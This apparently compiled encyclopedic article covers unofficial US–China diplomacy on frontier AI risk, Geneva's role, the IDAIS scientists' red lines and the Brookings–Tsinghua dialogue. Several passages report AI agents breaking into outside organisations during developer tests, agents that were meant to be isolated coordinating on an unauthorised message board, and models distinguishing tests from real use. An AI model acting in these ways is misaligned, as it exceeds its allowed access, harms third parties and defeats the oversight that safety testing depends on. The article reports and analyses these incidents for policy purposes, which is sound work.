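# Unofficial diplomacy between Western and Chinese institutions on frontier AI risk, and the role of Geneva and the United Nations

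## What unofficial diplomacy on AI is and how a dialogue is run

Unofficial diplomacy on artificial intelligence consists of meetings between people from rival countries, chiefly China and the United States, who discuss the dangers of advanced AI without speaking for their governments. Scientists, scholars, former officials and some company staff attend. Think tanks and universities host the meetings, usually in private, and the participants hope their conclusions will reach policymakers. Chinese and Western institutions have held such meetings since 2019.

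Official talks have been rarer. The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 (Xu and Sun, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, 2024). Later that year they reached an agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, and then the formal talks lapsed. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to set up a direct line for serious AI incidents. Unofficial meetings continued during the two-year gap. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), joint research on AI governance intensified while cooperation on policy broke down.

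### The three tracks

Diplomats number these channels by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments. Track two means talks between people outside government, often former officials, scholars or scientists, on matters that governments handle. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part in a private capacity.

The usual reference on unofficial diplomacy is Jones (2015), *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*. Peter Jones, a former official who now runs such dialogues, traces the term "track two" to Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer. In 1981 Montville wrote of "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that might help to resolve a conflict. Jones doubts that any definition will fit every case, because some participants have left official life, some remain very close to their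 governments, and some are serving officials attending in a private capacity. He calls all of these dialogues "track two", whereas people who write about AI dialogues mostly say "track 1.5" when a serving official attends. He also regrets the word "diplomacy", because the participants are not diplomats and cannot stand in for them.

Only track one talks can bind a state, but they depend on how the whole relationship is going. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the AI talks in 2026 for the research institute GovAI, recalls that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, the wider relationship also disrupts official talks on AI, which drift to American sanctions and technology restrictions and stall there.

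People in a track-two meeting have nothing to sign and no official position to defend. George Shultz, who was wary of the practice when he was US Secretary of State, writes in his foreword to Jones's book that it allows people to explore "without committing anyone to anything". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, defines track two as covering subjects that governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. This makes it suitable for ideas that are not ready for official talks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* leaves tests for dangerous capabilities to governments and recommends new approaches to safety as a topic for track two. The weakness of track two is that nobody in power has to listen to the participants.

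Track 1.5 partly fixes that. An official in the room hears the argument first-hand and can tell the scholars which proposals have no chance at home, but may also make everyone else more guarded. It is hard to tell how often the gain exceeds the loss, since Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, found less written about track 1.5 than about track two.

### Deniability and transfer

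Deniability means that a government can learn from an unofficial meeting and still disown it. Suppose a retired American general suggests that the two countries warn each other of serious AI accidents, and a Chinese scholar replies that Beijing would want the warning to go through a civilian office. Both can report the exchange at home. If either government dislikes the idea, neither has made or rejected an offer. Shultz used this deniability as Secretary of State, more than once telling his staff to inform a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with a track-two initiative.

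The drawback of deniability is that a listener cannot be sure whether a remark is private opinion or a message from a ministry. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than their American counterparts. They compare this with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms from 1957. The Soviet members had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. The Logan Act of 1799, which Jones quotes, also limits American participants. Under it, a citizen who deals with a foreign government without authority, in order to influence a dispute with the United States, risks a fine and up to three years in prison.

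Transfer is the passage of an idea from an unofficial meeting into official thinking or policy. *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (Carson, 2012) uses the word for outcomes that move from track two into official talks. A participant may brief a ministry, take the idea into a government post, or sign a public text that officials later read. Jones devotes a chapter to transfer and considers its results particularly hard to measure, partly because deniability gives an official who borrows an idea good reason not to say where it came from. The ITU maintains that unofficial statements on AI have informed later official negotiations. Supporting such a claim requires a traceable path from the meeting to the decision, not just a resemblance between two texts.

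### The risks under discussion

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 as one example, though that model is no longer at the frontier in 2026. Like the organisers of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Concordia also included narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering.

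"Extreme risks" are very large-scale harms, including biological weapons made with the help of AI, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some of these harms come from people misusing AI and others from the system's own behaviour.

Two incidents in 2026 made the second kind of worry concrete. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and on 20 July it found they were probably the attackers. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000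 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

On 30 July another American developer, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Neither incident was close to the scale that "extreme" implies. They matter to the dialogues because AI agents attacked outside organisations during their developers' tests, and because a similar accident could cross a border. Kimmel cites both agents that hack other companies and violent extremists who plan attacks with AI as reasons for the two governments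 to talk.

### One dialogue from start to finish

Guest and colleagues wrote the nearest thing to a manual, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It is about meetings on catastrophic risk without government representatives, where most of the American and Chinese participants would be technical people. Their advice rests largely on analogy. They studied Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They also drew on handbooks of track-two practice, which mostly concern violent conflict, and on their own experience, though they say their experience with safety dialogues is limited. The advice is sensible, but nobody has tested it by comparing AI dialogues that followed it with those that didn't.

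An organiser starts by finding a host and a funder, and the wrong funder can discredit the dialogue before it begins. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend foundations without strong ties to a party or a known hard or soft line on the other country. They also suggest a venue that neither side controls, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and that everyone can reach. Visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash.

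The host also needs a facilitator, known in the field as the "third party". Jones found no agreed training standard for the role; most people learn it by assisting someone else for years. Facilitators should be open about their motives from the start, because participants lose trust if they discover those motives later.

The next step is to choose the participants. Guest and colleagues look for people who want to solve the problem, follow the rules, are well connected to the institutions the dialogue is meant to influence, and are willing to think beyond official positions. These qualities do not always go together, because someone close to power may be the least free to speak, while an academic who speaks freely may have no official to report back to. Shultz gives priority to influence and wants participants whom others will listen to when they come home with an unwelcome idea. Xu and Sun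 complain that foreign-policy and military people have dominated the AI dialogues, with too few scientists and company experts to keep the discussion close to the technology.

Including experts from third countries can make a dialogue feel less like a contest between two powers, but it can also favor the American side. Guest and colleagues note that, among the ten countries that produce the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally.

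For the agenda, they advise starting with shared goals and technical questions. Technical problems more often have right answers that people can work towards together, and that habit may carry over into the harder political sessions. Guest and Williams (2024) add in *Topics for track IIs* that organisers should leave out subjects that would spread the know-how for dangerous systems, or reveal how far a country's capabilities have advanced when its government wants that kept quiet. Organisers may also circulate reading in advance, as they did with Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) before a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI.

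Translation also needs attention at this stage. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI "safety", which concerns harm a system may do, and AI "security", which concerns attacks on the system. Two delegations can therefore approve the same agenda item but expect to discuss different subjects. Guest and colleagues suggest shared glossaries and regard compiling one as useful cooperation in itself.

The meeting normally runs under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it or where that person works. The rule protects both the speaker and the proposal, which might become controversial at home if people knew which side had raised it.

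The typical format is what Jones calls a problem-solving workshop. Participants sit as equals, whatever the balance of power between their countries. They set aside their prepared positions and examine the causes of the dispute together before looking for solutions. The facilitator can supply facts or concepts, point out where two people are talking past each other, or describe what is happening in the room. Guest and colleagues retell a case of Jones's in which each of two groups thought its own side's politics messy and the other side's orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out.

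If the full group reaches an impasse, a smaller one may make more progress. Jones gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared experience of serving underwater gives them a basis for trust that their colleagues lack. According to a second commentary in China-US Focus, experts meeting behind closed doors on military AI have clarified terms, reviewed past cases and, most usefully in the writer's view, run simulations. Meals and excursions count as working time. Shultz sat in on an India–Pakistan nuclear dialogue at Stanford in 2011 and found the sessions "tough, even brutal at times", though productive.

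Some meetings end with a joint text, but many do not. A text can show that experts in both countries hold the same fears. Guest and colleagues consider this useful because each country may otherwise neglect safety, believing that the other will never reciprocate. Naming signatories makes a text more persuasive but exposes them, so organisers sometimes publish only some of the names. In one compromise, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the members of both delegations, but the discussion in Beijing that October was off the record.

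The Asilomar conference supports the case for more openness. Paul Berg, its main organiser, believed that the presence of journalists made the results legitimate, and the US National Institutes of Health later adopted recommendations from the conference statement. This is one of the clearest examples in the field of unofficial recommendations becoming official policy, but the participants were scientists proposing rules for their own laboratories, which is easier than persuading two rival governments.

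Guest and colleagues expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants' private conversations with their own institutions after the meeting. A former official may brief their old ministry, and a scientist may speak to the head of a laboratory. Officials can decline to listen, however. President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

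The organisers then plan the next round and decide whom to invite back. Returning participants build trust and already know the rules, while new ones widen the network and bring skills that the first group lacked. Guest and colleagues give no general ratio of returning to new participants. They advise making sure that everyone knows how little influence some participants have over their employers. Otherwise, a scientist can lose the group's trust if their company acts against their assurances between meetings.

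### Who convenes the talks

The table lists the main convenors. Concordia AI holds its own meetings and tracks those of others. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), written by a member of its staff, describes it as a social enterprise. The China AI Safety and Development Association is more a counterpart institution than a dialogue series. Its founders present it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so it gives those institutes a Chinese body to deal with.

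| Convenor or series | Base | Participants | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Washington and Beijing | Security specialists and former officials | 2019 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | No fixed seat | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | 2023 |
| Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund) | New York and Beijing | Former officials, scholars, think-tank and industry experts | Eighth round in October 2025 |
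| Concordia AI | Beijing | Scientists and policy experts | Held a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | China | Chinese AI safety institutions | February 2025 |

Concordia AI keeps the best-known count. Its May 2024 report found eight track 1.5 or track-two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, of which only two dealt mainly with frontier safety. In September 2026, Kimmel cites a Concordia figure of 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West. The figure appears in a passage about the two years after the official talks of May 2024, but he gives neither the exact period nor the criteria. The 12 may or may not include the earlier eight, and may exclude track 1.5 dialogues. The two figures are therefore poor evidence of growth, and neither shows how often each dialogue met or who attended.

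### Why Geneva recurs

Geneva recurs in this history mostly for practical reasons. The United Nations has its main European office there, and most member states keep a permanent diplomatic mission, so an institute can brief diplomats from dozens of countries without any of them having to travel. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing multilateral forum for arms-control negotiations, meets in Geneva, and the ITU has its headquarters there. In July 2026 the city hosted the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the UN convened all 193 member states, according to Brookings. The ITU held its AI for Good summit the same month. Swiss neutrality also helps. Switzerland belongs to no military alliance and has fairly good relations with both Washington and Beijing, whose officials met in Geneva for their first AI talks in 2024. However, the diplomats in Geneva do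 not decide AI policy in either capital, so they still have to pass on what they learn from a briefing to the officials who do.

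## Scientists who seek agreed red lines

In AI policy, a red line is a capability or behaviour that developers should never allow an AI system to have or show. Some track-two organisers want leading scientists from China and the West to agree on these lines first, so that diplomats have something specific to negotiate. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which met five times between October 2023 and April 2026.

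### The case for starting with scientists

Unlike officials who disagree about export controls, researchers in Beijing and Montreal can settle some of their disagreements by experiment. They read the same papers and can run the same tests, for example to see whether a model can copy itself onto another computer.

Scientists can also speak before the evidence is complete. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 that the future of general-purpose AI was highly uncertain and the stakes were significant, according to his organization's transcript. He therefore wanted the world to take precautions and agree soon on which risks are intolerable. A government that said the same would be admitting that its own companies' products might be dangerous, perhaps without a similar admission from its rival.

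Scientists may be most useful when they make a risk respectable for policymakers to discuss. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It found that safety came to be seen as a legitimate subject for policy partly because senior Chinese figures attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By July 2025 the concern had reached people closer to power. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai describes a speech by Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April. Zheng, who had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before, warned that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond human control. In July 2026 President Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in MIRI's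 *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Officials in Beijing can now raise the subject without seeming eccentric, though this does not prove that scientists changed Chinese policy.

The organisers' favourite precedent is the Pugwash conferences. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits them with influencing several arms-control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted one of the IDAIS meetings, so he is not neutral about the comparison.

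### Oxford: the first joint call

Four professors convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, has organised the later meetings. Heide also co-wrote the manual by Guest and colleagues on how to run such dialogues.

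Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, four of them from Chinese institutions. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on the eve of the Bletchley summit. The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

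The signatories also proposed red lines, without saying what they were, and an unusually strict penalty for crossing them. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers would have to satisfy regulators before deployment that a model would not cross a red line, and for the most advanced models they would have to do so during training too.

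### Beijing: five red lines

The second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as the local partner, produced the red lines. Roughly half of the two dozen or so signatories came from China, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Those from China included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. No employee of a leading Western developer signed. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed but may have taken part remotely, because Concordia AI thought his July 2025 trip to China was his first.

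IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

- Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban extends to a system that builds a new one as capable as itself or more so.
- Power seeking. No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence. The signatories did not define "unduly", so a regulator would have to.
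- Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. This is the only line that turns on what people could do with the system's help.
- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
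- Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The red line on deception protects the tests that the other lines depend on, because a model that can hide an ability can appear to lack it when tested. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception all apply to what a system can do, even if it never does it. This makes them strict and gives developers the difficult task of proving that an ability is absent.

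To enforce the red lines, IDAIS proposed that each country register models and training runs above set thresholds and align its requirements with those of other countries. An international audit would check whether each country's rules met the global standard, and a country that failed would lose access to world markets for its AI. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, and could use experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to do so. The loss of market access is the part of the proposal most likely to hurt a country that ignored the red lines. It also seems the part Washington and Beijing are least likely to accept, because each would have to let outsiders judge its domestic law.

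On the second day the scientists took the text to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.ai. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials were enthusiastic but does not name them, so outsiders cannot check what that enthusiasm meant.

### Venice: how to enforce the lines

Six months later, in September 2024, the Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute brought the group to Venice to work on enforcement. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic; and Ong Chen Hui, of the Singapore government's media and technology authority. The statement sets out three proposals.

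For emergency preparedness, each state would create an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every member adopted a minimum set of measures. Members would register powerful models, report incidents and write contingency plans. They would also set tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance.

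Under the safety assurance framework, developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a red line. The framework begins with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be approaching a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. Independent auditors would examine the developer's claims, and states could require outside experts to approve the safety case before training or deployment continued. Monitoring would continue after release, and automated checks would shut the model down if it was run in conditions the safety case did not cover.

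The research proposal concerns verification, or ways for a state to check safety claims made by a developer or another state. Possible methods include outside audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Some would have to work without exposing company secrets. The signatories wanted governments and philanthropists in many countries to pay for this work so that no single country controlled it.

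The published versions of the IDAIS statement differ on safety cases and research funding. The archived version defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, and calls for research funds worth "a significant fraction" of AI research spending. In the version that Gardels printed, a safety case shows a low probability of harm in a transparent and explainable way, and the funds should eventually reach a third of that spending. The difference over safety cases matters because a regulator could accept a well-reasoned argument long before anyone could produce a convincing quantitative analysis.

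The Oxford signatories had already used the phrase "global public good" when Gardels presented Venice as the first consensus between scientists of East and West on AI safety as such a good. The new part of the Venice statement was the mechanisms it proposed. Futurism complained that the statement was relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might come about. That criticism is fair if the Venice text is read on its own, but its drafters were relying on the red lines listed in Beijing.

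### Shanghai: deception in existing systems

The fourth dialogue took place from 22 to 25 July 2025, in partnership with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the American developer xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, also signed.

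The subject was misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and especially deception, where it misleads them about what it is doing. Earlier statements had mostly treated these as future dangers. This time the signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave case studies. Capability means that a system can do something, and propensity means that it tends to. A system that can deceive may never do so, but a tendency to deceive casts doubt on any assurance based on how the system behaves in tests.

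They asked developers to test their models rigorously, invite attempts to make them misbehave, and monitor them before and after release. They asked the international community to agree on verifiable red lines, with a body to coordinate standards and checks, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI observed that much of this repeated earlier statements. But the Shanghai lines cover behaviour, the things an AI must never do, while most of the Beijing lines covered ability. An inspector can look for forbidden behaviour without first proving that a model is incapable of it.

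The organisers again reported meetings with senior Chinese officials. Around the same time, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts mention safety but, as Concordia AI notes, do not specify which risks came up.

That week the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication and strategic deception. A co-host of the dialogue had begun to test models against these, and a companion technical report gives the results for 18 models.

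### London: attacks by outsiders

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and all four founders signed the declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the English and Chinese texts in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

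After discussing what AI systems might do on their own, the scientists considered what criminals, terrorists and lone individuals might do with them. They predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would have some hacking capabilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, but noted that by mid-2025 AI could already help non-experts with some laboratory steps.

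The signatories' requests were more practical than before. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They wanted defenders to get early access to new models to repair weaknesses before attackers found them, and developers to check the identity of users of the most dangerous capabilities. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, they suggested removing hazardous biological material from the training data. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice a customer assembling a pathogen.

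The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The declaration's focus on malicious use probably helps with this, because both governments can fear a terrorist with an AI system without admitting that their own developers are careless. But the focus also left a gap, because the declaration described loss of control mainly as a later danger. Three months afterwards, AI agents that no malicious outsider had sent broke into Hugging Face.

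### Trying to prove compliance with one line

A developer would have to measure a lot to show that a new model respects the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Before release, the company would have to prove that the model cannot, on its own, carry out an attack that causes serious financial losses.

Before the company can test its model, a regulator would have to choose a figure for "serious", say $10 million, because the IDAIS text contains none. The company then builds imitations of hospital or bank networks, gives the model good hacking tools, turns off its trained refusals, and records how often it completes an attack without human help. The refusals have to be off because the red line concerns the model's ability, and because determined users often find ways around them.

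If the model fails in all of *n* independent trials, a standard statistical rule allows the company to say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 failures, the limit is about one in a thousand. But a model runs in many copies. If each of 1,200 copies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the copies act independently, whereas the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged messages.

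With the models of 2026, the company would probably not see 3,000 failures, so it would be unlikely to get as far as the statistics. According to the London declaration, frontier systems can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Fattahi (2026), summarising the expert report *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that AI agents have placed in the top 5 per cent in cybersecurity competitions. Neither finding proves that a particular model could cause $10 million of damage unaided, but together they make it very hard to show that the strongest models couldn't.

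If the model failed to carry out a cyberattack in the test, that result would be suspect too. Fattahi also reports that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test may fail on the imitation network but succeed on a real one. The company would therefore have to show that the model complies with the red line on deception before it could rely on the cyberattack results, and it has no independent way to do that.

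The testing itself is dangerous, as the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 showed. A company learns less about the real world by testing on a sealed imitation network, but a more realistic test gives the model more ways to escape.

A mathematical proof would avoid the sampling problem, but nobody has one for systems like these. Yao said in July 2025 that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, lacks theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a formal verification project, but it checks the code that AI agents write, not the agents' behavior.

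The developer can still concede that the model is able to attack and argue that this ability is under control, by showing that only verified users can reach it, that monitors watch them, and that operators can stop the model. The London measures on identity checks and delayed release fit this approach. They may greatly reduce the danger, but they do not satisfy the Beijing line as written, which rules out the ability itself. Some Chinese experts would now replace fixed lines with graded responses.

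### Singapore: agreement on research

Singapore's government has sponsored a less demanding kind of agreement. At the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), scientists tried to identify safety research that experts everywhere would consider valuable, as explained in SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Their list covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control them in use. It reflects the priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Minlie Huang and Rongwu Xu of Tsinghua University took part.

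Chinese institutions were prominent in the second edition, which followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee with members from Tsinghua, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western developers, also had a seat.

Research priorities are easier to agree on than red lines because they don't require companies to halt products or states to admit inspectors. They are still relevant to red lines because they include the better tests and monitoring that the cyberattack example lacks. But the Singapore process does not independently confirm the IDAIS conclusions, because all four IDAIS founders sit on the 2026 steering committee.

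### Who signs, and whom a signature binds

The signatories chose themselves, so their agreement is weak evidence of what scientists in general believe. The same four professors started the series and still lead it, and a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to attend or sign. Another group, which met in Athens in 2025, discussed seven areas of unacceptable risk, from manipulation and child safety to autonomous weapons. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) cautions that its specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

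The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page, so the companies are not paying for its conclusions. Gardels places his hopes in "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside. Not everyone who signed fits that description, because some are executives or staff of AI developers. Their involvement makes the texts less disinterested but arguably more useful, because they know what a laboratory could carry out.

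The selection of participants also matters less for the political purpose of the dialogues than for the scientific one. The names of Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan on the page are enough to correct an official in Washington who believes that nobody in China takes loss of control seriously. But they are not evidence of how likely loss of control is, or of whether Beijing would accept an inspection.

The second part of the objection is that the statements are not binding. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin replies that many governments, including China's, have used them as "a critical and credible source of references" for policy and regulation. Zhang is a founder of the series and named no law or regulation, so his claim needs evidence from the governments themselves.

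Some of the requests do not depend on governments. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, signed the Beijing call for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. His company could do that without a treaty, and published accounts would show whether it had.

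## Security specialists who seek narrow agreements

IDAIS asked governments to submit their domestic AI rules to an international audit. Former officials and security scholars ask for much less, because they start with what Washington and Beijing might accept while still rivals, such as a common vocabulary or an emergency hotline. Much of what outsiders know about this approach comes from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

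### Mutual interest without trust

The first argument for involving these specialists is their experience in government. Colin Kahl, who has led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, was under secretary of defense for policy under President Biden. Ryan Hass of Brookings helped run an earlier state visit by Xi Jinping to the United States. They can predict which sentence of a draft their former departments would reject, and they know which people to call about the rest.

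These specialists also have more time than officials do. R. David Edelman, a former American official now at MIT, says in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that officials can't sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every problem, so they rely on outsiders to do it. He and Hass recorded the podcast at a UN conference where Edelman had just shared the stage with his Chinese counterpart. Edelman says outsiders may have better ideas than diplomats, though he does not claim they have better access.

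However, this kind of experience goes out of date. Kahl's former colleagues left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration may not welcome a proposal that suited Biden's.

The case also rests on motive. Edelman says the dialogue works in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Suppose a criminal group uses AI to attack an American bank and makes the attack appear to come from China. Washington might retaliate against China, which had done nothing. Beijing wants Washington to believe its denial, and Washington wants to know whom to punish. Both would therefore gain from a way to compare evidence quickly, even if they deeply distrust each other over Taiwan or the chip trade.

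Some trust is still needed, because a denial is useless if nobody believes it. The argument works best for arrangements that leave a country little worse off if its rival cheats. An emergency line does no harm if it goes unused, but a promise to limit one's own weapons is much riskier, because the other side may secretly keep building.

Some evidence suggests that the governments see the same overlap. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). GCSP also runs its own dialogues.

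Experience with older agreements between the two countries also supports a short agenda. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both governments benefit. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would therefore exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks.

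In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among the dialogue's members, Chris Meserole explained why it started with only two countries. Meserole, who helped found the dialogue when he worked at Brookings, argued that useful nuclear norms appeared first between the two superpowers and then spread. He hoped that norms on AI would do the same.

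### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Meserole and his colleagues worried about an arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had persuaded many people that AI was advancing faster than expected, and the two governments hardly discussed the subject. At a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, Brookings approached Fu Ying, who chaired the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and she agreed to a dialogue. Her American partner was John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings.

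The first three rounds took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. The participants kept them secret until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) described the discussions in separate essays in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The money came from the Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute, which later co-hosted the scientists' meeting in Venice. Fu Ying also signed two of the IDAIS statements, so the scientists and the security specialists overlap to some extent.

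The early rounds were about weapons. The two teams discussed whether AI-enabled weapons should have forbidden targets or geographic limits, how human oversight might prevent escalation, what data should be off limits for training, and how the two countries should build international norms. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale from semi-automated to fully automated, to specify more exactly where a human had to be involved.

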